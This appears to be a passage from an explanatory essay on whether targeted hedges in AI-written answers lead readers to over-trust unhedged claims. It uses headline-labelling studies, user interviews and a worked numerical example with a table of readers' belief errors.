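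A headline may lack a label because nobody checked it or because a fact-checker found it to be true. A reader who thinks the headline may have passed a check has a reason to believe it more. In the second study, labelling some true headlines as verified removed this ambiguity, and the effect disappeared and even slightly reversed.

The same reasoning applies to a biography with a few hedges, because a missing hedge can mean either that the model had high confidence in the claim or that it didn't express its uncertainty. The effect could be stronger there, since one writer produced all the claims. It could also be weaker, because a hedge may make readers trust the whole answer less. The highlights that Bo and colleagues tested lowered ratings of the advice in general. The headline studies can't show which effect is larger, because they used separate headlines and warnings from outside fact-checkers.

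Participants' comments on U-Lens suggest that readers may pay less attention to unmarked claims. One said of an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence", and another admitted to reading unmarked text less carefully. But a third, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems the tool had missed. These remarks come from interviews, and Mei and colleagues did not measure whether people were more likely to believe errors that were unmarked.

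An invented example shows when the effect would do harm. A long answer makes 100 claims, of which 25 are wrong, and the model hedges five wrong claims and five right ones. Half of the hedged claims are wrong (50% precision), twice the base rate, but only five of the 25 wrong claims are hedged (20% recall). Of the 90 unhedged claims, 70 (78%) are right and 20 are wrong. The table compares four readers by the mean squared error of their beliefs, the measure used for the Ellvand biography.

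| What the reader sees and assumes | Belief in hedged claims | Belief in unhedged claims | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges, fairly trusting | – | 85% | 0.198 |
| Blanket caveat, knows the overall error rate | – | 75% | 0.188 |
| Targeted hedges, knows how many errors they miss | 50% | 78% | 0.181 |
| Targeted hedges, treats other claims as checked | 50% | 95% | 0.207 |

The last reader is worse off than the one who saw no hedges, even though the hedges were placed much better than chance. This reader loses more by believing 20 errors more strongly than they gain by doubting the other five. In this example, targeted hedges do worse than the caveat once belief in the unhedged claims rises above about 87%.

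Higher recall would remove most of the problem. If the model hedged 20 of the 25 wrong claims and 20 right ones, 92% of the unhedged claims would be right. A reader who was 95% confident in each unhedged claim would be only slightly overconfident, and the mean squared error would fall to 0.147.

### What a blanket caveat leaves undone

The reply to this objection is that readers can't tell from a blanket caveat which claims to check. Suppose the reader of the 100 claims has time to check five, like the participants who tested U-Lens. Five claims chosen at random would contain 1.25 errors on average, and five hedged claims would contain 2.5. Readers with a blanket caveat can do better than random by checking suspicious details such as exact dates, but the caveat doesn't help them find those details.

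Targeted hedges can still do harm if they lead a careful reader to stop checking early. Someone who would have checked all 100 claims but stops after the ten hedged ones misses 20 errors. Few people check every statement in a biography, so this comparison is unrealistic for most readers. It matters more for a medical report or a legal document, where someone may have a duty to check everything.

An answer can also combine targeted hedges with a general statement about checking. Mei and colleagues recommend that systems state clearly what they have and have not checked. A biography with targeted hedges could add, "I have marked the details I doubt most, but I have not verified the others." Readers could still use the hedges to choose what to check first, and the added sentence would address the same ambiguity that the "verified" labels removed for headlines. Labelling the other claims "certain"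 would be riskier, because confident mistakes would get the label too.
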